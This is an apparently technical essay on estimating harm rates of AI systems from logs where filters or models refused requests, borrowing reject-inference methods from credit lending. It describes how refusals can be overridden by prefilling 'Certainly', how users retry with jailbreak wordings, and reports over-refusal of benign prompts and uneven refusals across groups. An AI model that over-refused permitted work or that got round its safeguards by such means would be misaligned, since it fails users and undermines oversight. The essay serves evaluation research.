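# Reject inference for AI safety evaluations: estimating behaviour on refused requests

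## What deployment logs record, and how lenders meet the same problem

Consumer lenders can observe repayment only on the loans they grant. Reject inference is a family of statistical methods that use the outcomes of accepted applicants to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Reject Inference*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, describes this task as a missing-data problem. Statisticians have had a general theory of such problems since the 1970s.

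Companies that run AI models have a similar gap in their records. A deployed chatbot refuses some requests, and separate filters block others. An operator can measure how often the system produces harmful responses by having a grader, either a person or another model, read the logged responses. But the logs contain substantive responses only to the requests that the system answered. Whether the lenders' methods can fill the gap depends on how requests are refused and what the log records when they are.

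A request is a user message together with its conversation and any system instructions, as the deployed system received them. The system serves a request when it shows the user a substantive response. It refuses a request when the model declines, or when a filter blocks the request or the response. The outcome is the grader's verdict on whether a response is harmful.

### The path of a request

A request can be blocked or refused at up to three points. An input filter, a classifier that checks the request, can block it before the model runs. If the request gets through, the model writes a response, which may be a refusal of a few sentences. An output filter then checks the response and can withhold it. Not every operator runs both filters. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that filter only the input, only the response, or both, as well as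 a fourth design in which a second model rewrites a flagged response and the filter checks the rewrite.

Input filters leave the least evidence in deployment logs. If a filter acts before the model runs, there is no response to log. According to *process blocked responses*, a page of Google's developer documentation, a blocked prompt produces a reason for the block and no candidate response. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an error message that lists a severity for each of four categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence). An analyst can therefore learn something about why the filter blocked a request, but not what the model would have written.

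When a model refuses in its own words, a grader can read the text and will normally label it harmless, since it contains little besides the refusal. That label is correct for what the user saw, but it gives no information about what the model would have written had it complied. Harmless refusals and harmless answers are easy to confuse in a spreadsheet that marks both as "not harmful".

When an output filter blocks a response, the model has already produced text that could be graded, but the developer whose application called the model does not receive it. Google's interface returns an empty candidate with a reason for stopping, and Microsoft's returns the finish reason "content_filter" and withholds the text. Google's *Safety settings* documents a newer interface in which the whole call fails with an error, whether the filter blocked the input or the response. These pages cover what outside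 developers receive. A provider could keep the withheld text on its own servers, which would give an evaluator inside the company outcomes that an outside evaluator lacks.

In practice, the checkpoints are harder to separate. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a classifier can decline a request before any output or partway through it, and tells developers to discard the partial output. This leaves a stop reason, an empty content field and usually a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases. Of the responses to 305 refused questions on one medical benchmark, 266 had no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning despite being marked as refusals. Microsoft also offers a mode in which the filter runs alongside the response,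 so a request can be partly served before it is refused, and the user may read up to about 1,000 characters of offending text.

Developers can also use fallback, where Anthropic's interface passes a refused request to a different model, which answers instead. Later turns of the same conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. An analyst who attributes every answer in such a log to the first model is measuring a mixture of the two.

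Each checkpoint's share of refusals differs sharply between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks to six production models and used the response metadata to separate the checkpoints. On Claude Opus 5, the input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so the classifier accounted for about half of the apparent refusals. The benchmarks' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 stopped prompts benign. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the input classifier stopped none and the model wrote 1,990 refusals. Logs from two systems with similar refusal rates can therefore be missing quite different data.

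### The lender's version

A lender scores each applicant with a scorecard, a statistical model that estimates the probability of repayment from the applicant's characteristics. It grants the loan if the score is above a cut-off, unless another rule or a member of staff intervenes. Months or years later, the lender knows which borrowers repaid (the "good" risks) and which defaulted (the "bad" ones), and it fits the next scorecard to those records. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) describes how credit modellers build the scorecard on financed clients only, then apply it to the "through-the-door" population, meaning everyone who applies.

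Lending terms translate fairly directly to AI. A request corresponds to an applicant, serving the request to accepting the applicant, and a harmful response to a default. Whatever the log holds about a request corresponds to the application file. In lending the borrower produces the default, whereas the operator's own system produces the harmful response, and this difference matters later.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, distinguish two problems with using data only on accepted applicants. A scorecard trained on this data may predict poorly for other applicants. A lender that tests a scorecard on it will overestimate the scorecard's performance, because the accepted applicants are those whom an earlier scorecard ranked as least risky. Most of the lending literature concerns the first problem. A safety evaluator usually has the second, because the aim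 is to measure a system, not to train one. A method's success at improving scorecards is therefore only indirect evidence that it can correct a harm rate.

The lending literature uses "augmentation" for two different methods. Ehrhardt and colleagues use it for a method that gives financed clients more weight the less likely that kind of client was to get a loan. Kozodoi and colleagues and the Open Risk Manual use it for predicting how rejected applicants would have turned out and adding them to the data. From here on, "augmentation" means predicting outcomes for refused cases and adding those cases to the data, and the weighting method is called "reweighting".

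### Kinds of missingness

Let *A* be 1 if the system served a request and 0 if it refused. Let the outcome *Y* be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For a refused request, *Y* refers to the response it would have received. Let *X* be everything on record about the request. In lending, *A* is acceptance, *Y* is default and *X* is the application file. The standard theory distinguishes three situations by what the chance of acceptance depends on.

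Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when every request has the same chance of service, whatever it contains and however harmful its response would be:

P(A | X, Y) = P(A)

A lender that drew lots among its applicants would be in this position. No lender works that way, and no safety filter does either.

Outcomes are *missing at random* when the chance of service may depend on the record, but depends on nothing further that is related to the outcome:

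P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X)

A lender that decides only by a score computed from the application file satisfies this condition. The name misleads many readers, because such a lender's decisions are not random in any ordinary sense. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that the condition can also be written as P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), which means that accepted and rejected applicants with identical files would default at the same rate. The condition is also called *ignorability*. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the two names as synonyms, as we do from here on, although Ehrhardt and colleagues reserve "ignorable" for cases that also meet a technical requirement on the model's parameters.

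Outcomes are *missing not at random* when refusal and the unseen outcome stay related even among requests with identical records:

P(A | X, Y) ≠ P(A | X)

In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender's staff reject an applicant because of a county court judgment (a British court order to pay a debt), but the scorecard's data do not include such judgments. Two applicants then look the same in the file, though the rejected one was the worse risk.

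*Positivity* is a separate condition. It requires that every kind of request has some chance of service:

P(A = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs

Positivity fails in Ehrhardt and colleagues' example of a lender that never finances jobless people, because its records contain no jobless borrowers to learn from. Choe and colleagues, who study classifiers that may decline to answer, require slightly more. Every input must have at least some fixed chance, above zero, of being answered. Neither positivity nor ignorability guarantees the other. For example, a strict cut-off on a recorded score makes outcomes missing at random but breaks positivity for everyone below the cut-off. A filter that blocks every request above a fixed risk score has the same structure.

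### An invented example

The figures in the following table are invented. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100,000 requests a risk score, the operator sorts the requests into three bands by score, and graders read every served response.

| Risk band | Requests | Served | Refused | Harmful among served | Harmful rate among served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 89,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 0.10% |
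| Middle | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 2.0% |
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 95,200 | 4,800 | 229 | 0.24% |

The refusal rate of 4.8% is high for ordinary traffic, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs through a system with filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the filters blocked about 0.15% of them, not counting refusals written by the model itself.

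In the bottom row, 229 of the 95,200 served responses were harmful, or 0.24%. That rate is correct for served requests, but the refused requests have a different mix of risk levels. Low-risk requests make up 93% of served requests and only 21% of refused ones, while high-risk requests make up 0.2% of served requests and 37.5% of refused ones. The 0.24% rate is therefore based almost entirely on low-risk and middle-risk requests.

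Real refusals are lopsided in the same way. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for danger, reports a test in which models were asked to judge 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin items and 18 of the benign ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Both error rates exclude refused items, so each model's rates describe only the roughly half of the test that it answered.

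In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, responses to prompts that an input filter would have blocked were harmful nearly twice as often as responses to the rest. Hu and colleagues ran 1,250 hand-written prompts with the external filters switched off, so every prompt got a response, and human graders found 46 of the responses harmful (3.68%). Of these, 30 came from the 622 prompts the filter would have blocked (4.8%) and 16 from the other 628 (2.55%). The prompt set deliberately included many harmful requests, so these percentages do not carry over to ordinary traffic, but the selection effect does. Hu and colleagues chose a different main safety measure partly because an operator can lower the harmful rate among shown responses by blocking more.

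Refused cases are not always worse than answered ones. Okonkwo and colleagues scored answers to MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, for correctness instead of harm. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions. Preclinical science questions made up 92.3% of those it refused and 45.1% of those it answered. Most of the refused questions do not seem to have been hard. Counting refusals as misses, the model missed 258 questions, and three other models all answered 215 of those correctly. Choe and colleagues make the general point formally. A system's average score on the cases it answers equals its *counterfactual score* (the average it would get if it could never abstain) only in special circumstances, such as when answers are missing completely at random.

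Estimating the rate separately in each band can also give the wrong answer. In the high band, the system served 200 requests and refused 1,800. If chance determined which were served, the 200 are a fair sample of the band. But the filter may have refused requests because of a detail of the wording that the risk band does not capture. If that detail also makes a harmful response more likely, the rate of 20 in 200 is too low for the 1,800 refused requests, and the table does not show by how much.

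## What it means to ask how a model would have behaved

For a refused request, the outcome *Y* is the grader's verdict on the response it would have received. This definition doesn't specify how the request would have received a response. The operator might have switched off a filter, the model might have complied on a second try, or the developer might have trained a model that never refuses. Each of these could produce different text, and the grader's verdict on that text does not directly measure harm to a person.

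### Four questions in one phrase

Whenever the filter is a separate component, it is well defined to ask what the same model would have answered with the filter off, because the filter can be disconnected while the model, its instructions and its settings stay the same. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 970 benchmark prompts without a filter, stored the responses, and worked out what users would have seen under various filter policies. Their keyword detector classified 196 of the responses as refusals, so the filter-off response to a blocked request may also be a refusal.

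When the model itself refuses, an evaluator can ask what another random draw from the same model would have said, given that it did not refuse. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so a prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. This question requires no change to the model. The target is

P(Y = 1 | X = x, the model complies)

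which exists only if the model has some chance of complying with request *x*.

For many prompts that chance is hard to detect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label, though some of the changes were errors by the judge. The rest got the same label all 20 times. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By this measure, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Sampling again would therefore yield many answers to copyright requests but probably very few to self-harm requests, where an evaluator may most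 want them.

If we ask what a model would have said had it been trained without refusals, we are asking about a different model, and there are many ways to make one. A developer could leave refusals out of the training data, fine-tune the finished model on compliant answers, or suppress refusals by altering the model's internal activations as it runs. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) uses the last approach to expose social biases that refusals hide. The resulting models may answer differently, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies the intervention.

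Epidemiologists have debated a similar problem. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who considered what would have happened to obese people had their body-mass index been 20. They found the question too vague because exercise and liposuction could both lower weight but affect mortality differently. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary from the same debate, adds that the intervention should be specific but need not be feasible. So an outside evaluator who cannot retrain a model can still ask a meaningful question about a retrained one, provided the question specifies the training recipe.

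Finally, the question can be about what harm would have followed in the world. That depends on what the user would have done with the response, and on what the user did without it, such as asking another model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that they counted answers to prompts labelled harmful, not verified harms. One of them read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to such prompts and found that six were safe. Even a harmful answer may go unused, and deployment logs seldom record what the user does after the conversation.

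Asking what would have happened is simpler in lending. "Would this applicant have repaid?" still needs an amount and an interest rate, but the lender decides whether to lend and the borrower does the repaying, so one can imagine a different decision without imagining a different borrower. An external filter can be separated from the model behind it in the same way. When the model itself declines, however, the refusal is part of the behaviour the evaluator set out to measure, so asking what it would have done had it not refused means, to some extent, imagining a different model. Outcomes are also easier to establish in lending, because a default is an event, whereas a harm label is someone's interpretation of a text.

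### The counterfactual score

Choe and colleagues give the filter-off question a precise form for classifiers that may abstain. Their classifier has two parts, a base predictor *f* and an abstention rule *π*. Given an input *X*, it forms a prediction *f*(*X*) and then abstains with probability *π*(*X*). Let *R* be 1 if it abstains and 0 if it reveals the prediction, so that *R* = 1 − *A* in the earlier notation. The score *S* measures how good the prediction is, whether or not anyone sees it. The counterfactual score is the average of *S* over all inputs:

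ψ = E[S] = E[S | R = 0] · P(R = 0) + E[S | R = 1] · P(R = 1)

Choe and colleagues call the average score on answered cases, E[S | R = 0], the selective score. Coverage, the share of inputs answered, is P(R = 0). An evaluator can compute both from a log, but not E[S | R = 1], the average score of the hidden predictions. If S is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, then 1 − ψ is the harm rate of a system that cannot refuse.

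Choe and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 inputs, half easy and half hard. Classifier A is right on all 50 easy inputs. It would be right on 80% of the hard ones, but it abstains on 40 of them. It therefore answers 60 inputs and gets 58 right, which gives it a coverage of 60% and a selective score of 97%. It would also have been right on 32 of the 40 inputs it declined, so its counterfactual score is 90%. Classifier B abstains at the same rates but would be right on only 60% of the hard inputs. Its selective score is 93%, about three points below A's, while its counterfactual score is 80%, ten points below A's.

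A safety team might reasonably object that a filter is supposed to hide bad answers. An older measure by Condessa and colleagues (2017) rewards this by adding the share of inputs the classifier answered correctly to the share on which it abstained and would have been wrong. On this measure B beats A, 72% to 66%. Choe and colleagues prefer the counterfactual score when someone may come to depend on the hidden predictions, for example when a partly self-driving car hands control to an inattentive driver. For a chatbot, the hidden responses matter if users get past the filter, the operator loosens it, or another company deploys the same model without it.

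The definition needs a prediction that exists apart from the decision to abstain. Output filters meet this condition, and input filters do too if the evaluator can run the model on a blocked request. But a model that declines in its own words produces answers and refusals by the same process, so a refused request has no separate *f*(*X*). The evaluator has to choose what *f* stands for, which could be the whole model (including its refusals), the model's responses when it complies, or a specified retrained model. These choices give different values of ψ, and estimating any of them from answered cases also requires assumptions such as ignorability and positivity.

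### Four awkward cases

Statisticians who work on clinical trials distinguish an outcome that nobody recorded from one that does not exist. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an asthma patient who dies in week 6 of a trial that measures lung function in week 12. The week-12 measurement is not missing data, because nobody could have taken it. Both situations can be common in one trial. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses a trial of radiotherapy for advanced cancer in which, at eight weeks, 248 of the 686 patients had a quality-of-life score, 171 were alive without one, and 267 had died.

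*An answer withheld by an output filter* is missing data in the ordinary sense, because the text exists. In one of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's set-ups, the filter withheld 13 answers. One of the two researchers read them all and judged seven harmful and six safe, so an evaluator who assumed that every withheld answer was harmful would have been wrong about six of them.

When a prompt is always refused, what an evaluator can learn depends on what refuses it. If an input filter blocks the prompt, the evaluator can switch the filter off and generate a response. If the model itself always declines, switching the filter off yields no compliant responses to examine, and the evaluator can only ask how a retrained model would behave. Establishing that a model always refuses is also hard. After 20 refusals in 20 independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the compliance rate is still about 14%. A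 model that complies once in a thousand tries would very likely refuse all 20 times, yet still produce many answers in a large deployment.

A partial answer is neither a clear refusal nor a full answer. If the user saw something substantive, the system served the request, and the grader should judge the text as it stands. The outcome was observed, even if a fuller answer might have been worse. How partial answers are counted can change a comparison considerably. In Larsen's test, Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 92.5%, a gap of 14 points. Counting partial answers as refusals raises the rates to 92.9% and 99.0% and shrinks the gap to about six points.

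Graders also have trouble with such answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared automated judges and found that their measurements of excessive refusal agreed almost perfectly (*r* = 0.990), but their measurements of harmful compliance in borderline responses agreed only weakly (*r* = 0.356). The judges disagreed most about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

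*A conversation that would have continued* is the hardest of the four. A request includes the conversation so far, so asking about the next response is no harder than before. But to say how the whole conversation would have gone, the evaluator must also specify how the user would have behaved. People who get a refusal may rephrase, give up or go elsewhere, so the next request in the log is partly a result of that refusal. If the system had answered, some logged requests would not have been sent and others would have replaced them. The counterfactual score averages over the inputs in the evaluation data, so computing it on logged requests assumes that users would send the same requests to a system that had stopped refusing. That may be a fair approximation for a brief test, but it is a poor one once attackers learn that the filter is gone.

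### When no correction is wanted

Many safety claims concern the product as people used it. If the claim is that users rarely saw harmful responses, a refusal is a known result, because the user saw no harmful response. Estimating what the model might have said would replace a correct number with the answer to a different question. Kahan and colleagues call the equivalent approach in trials a composite strategy, in which the analyst assigns a set outcome value to any patient who has a given event. The value must suit the question. In a covid-19 study that counts days on a ventilator, patients who die early may have fewer such days, so an analysis that ignores this would make death look like a good result. Similarly, a refusal can count as "no harm" in a measure of exposure to harmful responses without counting as a success in a measure of usefulness.

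Hu and colleagues define two harm rates with the same numerator, the number of harmful responses shown to users. Harmful Exposure divides this number by all incoming turns, including blocked ones, which gives the chance that sending a message leads to a harmful response. Harmful-Response Rate divides the same number by all responses shown, which gives the chance that a response someone reads is harmful. The next table applies both rates to the invented log of 100,000 requests and shows what two further changes would do.

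| System | Responses shown | Harmful ones shown | Harmful Exposure | Harmful-Response Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 95,200 | 229 | 0.229% | 0.241% |
| Also blocks the 200 high-band responses | 95,000 | 209 | 0.209% | 0.220% |
| Instead blocks 10,000 harmless responses | 85,200 | 229 | 0.229% | 0.269% |

More blocking improves the Harmful-Response Rate only when the blocked requests are riskier than average, as in the second row. The model is no safer, but the rate falls because it no longer counts those requests. Blocking harmless responses makes the rate worse. More blocking can also improve Harmful Exposure, Hu and colleagues' main safety measure, and can never make it worse. A system that blocks everything scores zero, the best possible result. Hu and colleagues therefore report Harmful Exposure alongside Usefulness, the share of turns that end in a relevant, harmless response.

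The choice of denominator can decide a comparison. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, filtering only inputs gave a Harmful Exposure of 1.28%, against 2.40% for filtering only responses, but the Harmful-Response Rates were nearly equal, at 2.55% and 2.65%. In a more worrying case, cited by Choe and colleagues, a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver moments before a crash. A crash rate that covers only the time when the software is in control would leave out those crashes.

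Researchers outside content moderation handle refusals in several ways, sometimes within one paper. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counts refusals as correct on a disinformation task and excludes them on three question-answering tasks. On the medical questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times and the version trained to be warmer refused 50 times, so their accuracy figures cover somewhat different questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, scores failed responses as zero, including 47 from the model Fable that safety guardrails had stopped. Each convention may suit its purpose, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which one was used.

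Dropping refusals is the hardest convention to defend when comparing two systems. Pham and colleagues note that many trials exclude patients who died, which does not correspond to any clear question about the treatment. Similarly, if two chatbots are each scored only on the requests they answered, their scores cover different sets of requests. An evaluator could instead compare them on the requests that both would answer. That question is clear, but it leaves out every request that one would answer and the other would refuse.

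### When the refusal is the harm

In some evaluations, the evaluator should measure the refusals themselves. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied tests of social bias that discard refusals before grading. They ran three small open models on prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Of the 720 responses, half concerned attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting someone a room, and half concerned actions, such as whether to give housing assistance. The usual filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B. On the attitude prompts, that model refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the action prompts, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

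Kashif and colleagues then added the refusals back and scored all the responses with seven instruments: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four judge models. None identified the gap in refusals. Several measured less bias than before, because a polite refusal contains nothing that looks biased. Without the refusals, Mistral flagged attitude responses about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as those about Americans, and adding the refusals cut the ratio to 3.78. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can" and matched it in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues argue that a better judge would not help, since each instrument scores one response at a time and the disparity is visible only across many.

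Reject inference would not help either. Even if it showed that the missing answers about North Koreans would have been fair, the model would still have refused those requests more than twice as often on one set of prompts. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed answers, with a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Their evidence of uneven refusals comes from one small model, and some of its refusals may reflect sanctions on North Korea more than prejudice, so the gap may be a different size in other systems.

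Even counting refusals takes care. The original filter missed 20 of Llama's refusals on the action prompts because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Counting those 20 as answers lowers the ratio of refusal rates on that set from 1.76 to 1.15.

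## When the missing outcomes can be ignored

An evaluator who wants a harm rate for all requests, including the refused ones, has to assume something about responses that nobody saw. The usual assumption, called ignorability, is that refused requests would have turned out like served ones with identical records. Despite the name, the evaluator usually can't leave the refused requests out. Chen and Åstebro (2003) point out in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference* that when lending data are missing at random, accepted applicants are enough to estimate how default depends on recorded characteristics, but not to estimate the overall default rate. A safety evaluator usually wants the overall rate, and so must still account for the kinds of request that the system refused, though under ignorability their outcomes can be estimated from served requests of the same kind.

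### A proof for classifiers that abstain

Choe and colleagues prove that ignorability holds for a classifier that may abstain, as long as its training data are independent of the evaluation data. Suppose the classifier labels photographs. Let *L* be the correct label for photograph *X*, and let *ξ* be a random number that the classifier draws when it decides whether to abstain. The score and the abstention are then

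S = s(f(X), L)  and  R = r(π(X), ξ)

For a given photograph, the score can vary only with *L* and the abstention only with *ξ*. The classifier draws *ξ* independently of the photographs and their labels, so abstention is unrelated to the score among identical photographs. The classifier doesn't have access to the correct label, so a wrong answer can't itself cause it to abstain. It may abstain because the photograph is blurry, but the evaluator has the photograph too.

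The proof holds whether the input causes the label, the label causes the input, or some unrecorded factor influences both. It can fail if the classifier was trained on the evaluation photographs, because the abstention rule may then have learned from their correct labels. Choe and colleagues mention this risk for public datasets and suggest evaluating on data the developer never had, such as a hospital's own patient records.

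A chatbot's logs put four premises of this proof under strain:

- The evaluator has the same input that the system used.
- The rules for answering and refusing stay fixed.
- The answer follows from the input, with no chance involved.
- Whatever decides to refuse can't see what determines the score.

Choe and colleagues do not discuss generated text, so the application of these premises to language models below is our own reasoning.

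### Lending decisions based on missing information

Lenders often violate the first premise. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) classifies lending data by whether the lender followed its old scorecard exactly and by what the new model leaves out.

| Case | How the lender decided | What the new model leaves out | Missing at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | By the old scorecard alone | Something in the old scorecard that affects default | No |
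| 1b | By the old scorecard alone | Nothing that affects default | Yes |
| 2a | With extra information, such as staff overrides | The extra information, which affects default | No |
| 2b | With extra information | Nothing; the extra information affects default | Yes |
| 2c | With extra information | Nothing; the extra information does not affect default | Yes |

Case 1a can arise without any human discretion. If a lender rejects everyone with a county court judgment, none of its borrowers has one, and the variable drops out of the next model. The data are then missing not at random, even though the lender only followed a written rule. Extra information that nobody recorded and that has no bearing on default, such as a clerk's mood, leaves the data missing at random, and the table has no row for it.

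Chen and Åstebro disagree with Banasik and Crook about case 1b, arguing that a good scorecard makes lending data missing not at random because the applicants most likely to default get the lowest scores. Banasik and Crook are right under the standard definition, because a strict cut-off on a recorded score violates positivity but not ignorability.

The missing cases can also be better risks than they look, because some relevant information is not recorded. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that some accepted applicants never return the contract, perhaps because another lender made a better offer. Their outcomes are missing although they may be good risks. Staff may also see proof that an applicant is reliable and finance that person even though the scorecard rejected them.

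### What a chat log leaves out

Unrecorded information can do less damage in AI than in lending, because a chatbot's response depends only on what the model receives, whereas a borrower's hidden traits affect repayment directly. Suppose an input filter is stricter with accounts that have broken the rules before, and the log omits account history. If the model doesn't receive that history either, it will produce the same range of responses to the same text whoever sent it. The omission is then harmless as long as the analyst compares requests with identical text, unless the model has a memory of the user's earlier chats.

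System instructions are more of a problem, because they can affect both the refusal and the response. In an invented example, a medical publisher and a role-play app deploy the same model, and their users send a particular message equally often. Under the publisher's instructions, the system serves 90% of these requests, and 1% of the responses are harmful. Under the app's instructions, it serves 10%, and 20% of the responses are harmful. In each deployment, the refused requests would have had the same harmful rate as the served ones. An analyst whose log lacks the system instructions would find that the system serves the message half the time and that 2.9% of the served responses are harmful. If the system had served the refused requests too, 18.1% of those responses would have been harmful.

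The effect of a manual override depends on what the reviewer read. A reviewer who decides from the request alone acts like an input filter. If the reviewer reads a draft response before releasing it, the decision depends on the same text that the grader will judge later, so the missing outcomes cannot be ignored even if the log contains the whole request.

Most messages occur only once, so analysts usually have to compare similar requests rather than identical ones. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, did this to measure whether users send another message after a refusal. The study covers 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It treats refusal as random among prompts with similar moderation scores and similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). Some matches are exact. For example, Vicuna-13b refused to write a violent speech for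 gangsters in one conversation and answered the identical prompt in another. Other matches are looser, such as one between a prompt about cursing at neighbours and a prompt about destroying someone's house. A harm grader might judge the answers to those two quite differently.

Adjusting for even an imperfect record can remove much of the distortion. Among risky prompts to Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap fell to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for content. Kireyev states that the underlying assumption "is not a test" and that the record could miss writing style and signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

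Refusal rules also change while a log is being collected. In Kireyev's largest groups of conversations, the refusal rate tripled during the collection period. If only the filter changed, the model would still respond to a given text as before. But if the operator also replaced the model, earlier and later requests would differ in both their chance of refusal and the harmfulness of the responses. The analyst therefore needs to know which model version handled each request. Kireyev could check this in WildChat, where at least 99.7% of each group's conversations came from a single version. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, and it does not record the temperature, which users could change with a slider. Where dates were available, adjusting for them changed Kireyev's estimates by at most 0.13 points. This is reassuring for estimates of whether users continue, but estimates of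 a harm rate could be more sensitive to the adjustment.

Users who rephrase until they get an answer can bias an estimate in the opposite direction from a filter. In one of Kireyev's groups, risky prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal were retries or escalations of the refused request. The analyst can treat each attempt as a separate request if the log holds the full text, but if it holds only a topic, the failed attempts look the same as the one that succeeded. The successful wording may be a jailbreak that also draws out a more harmful response, in which case an estimate based on the served request will be too high for the refused ones.

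Some users in that group did not rephrase their requests. Of their messages after a refusal, 41% were empty. An empty message made the system try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. Repeated attempts also make a log less informative than its size suggests. When Kireyev accounted for repeat users in this group, the standard error became 6.55 times as large.

### A fresh attempt or an overridden refusal

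Choe and colleagues' classifier makes one prediction per input, but a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so even a complete record of the request does not determine the outcome. Ignorability then depends on whether the refusal and the outcome share any of that randomness, which depends on where the evaluator imagines intervening. We have added this last distinction to Choe and colleagues' analysis. In the table, we assume that the log contains the complete request.

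| What refused | What the evaluator imagines | Does ignorability hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The filter is off and the model responds | Yes, because the filter acted before any response existed |
| The model | A fresh attempt in which the model complies | Yes, by construction |
| The model | The same attempt, with the refusal overridden after the model has reasoned | No, unless the log also contains the reasoning |
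| Output filter | The withheld response reaches the user | No, because the filter read the response |

A fresh attempt uses new random draws, so the earlier refusal does not affect it. The served responses to the same request are also attempts in which the model complied, so they are a fair sample of the behaviour the evaluator wants to estimate. The practical difficulty is that some requests have no served responses, which violates the positivity assumption.

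Overriding a refusal is different because many models write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a toxin on half its attempts, after concluding that the user is a student, and refuses on the other half, after concluding that the user is a poisoner. An engineer could take a refused attempt, keep the reasoning and force the response to open with "Certainly". The resulting text might be more dangerous than the answers users received, because the reasoning had already worked through a poisoning, or it might be vaguer. Those answers are poor evidence either way, since they all followed reasoning about a student.

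Kireyev's study avoids this problem because its outcome is the user's behaviour. Randomness in the model's sampling may determine which user gets a refusal, but it is unrelated to how persistent that user is. When the outcome is harm, the same randomness also affects the text that the grader reads.

### What an output filter does to the log

Output filters are the clearest case in which ignorability fails. In an invented example, 30% of a model's responses to a single prompt are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 responses, 300 are harmful, and the filter blocks 270 of them. The other 700 are harmless, and it blocks 35. Users see the remaining 695 responses, of which 30 (4.3%) are harmful.

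Every request in this example is identical, so the analyst can adjust for the prompt perfectly. The adjusted estimate is still 4.3%, although the model's true rate is 30%, because 270 of the 305 withheld responses (88.5%) were harmful.

If *h* is the model's true harmful rate, *b* the share of harmful responses that the filter blocks and *c* the share of harmless ones, the rate among served responses is

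P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = h(1 − b) / [h(1 − b) + (1 − h)(1 − c)]

This equals *h* when the filter blocks harmful and harmless responses equally often. The next table keeps *h* at 30% and *c* at 5%.

| Harmful responses blocked | Responses served | Harmful rate among served |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 69.5% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 66.8% | 0.4% |

The better the filter, the less the log reveals about the model behind it.

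A fresh attempt does not help here. A new, unfiltered response would have no connection with the earlier block, but the served responses all passed the filter, so they are not a representative sample of unfiltered responses. A larger log does not help either. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) gives the example of a survey in which very rich and very poor people are reluctant to state their income. Even infinitely many replies would not reveal the true distribution of income, because income affects who replies. Some methods allow for this kind of selection, but they need further assumptions or data.

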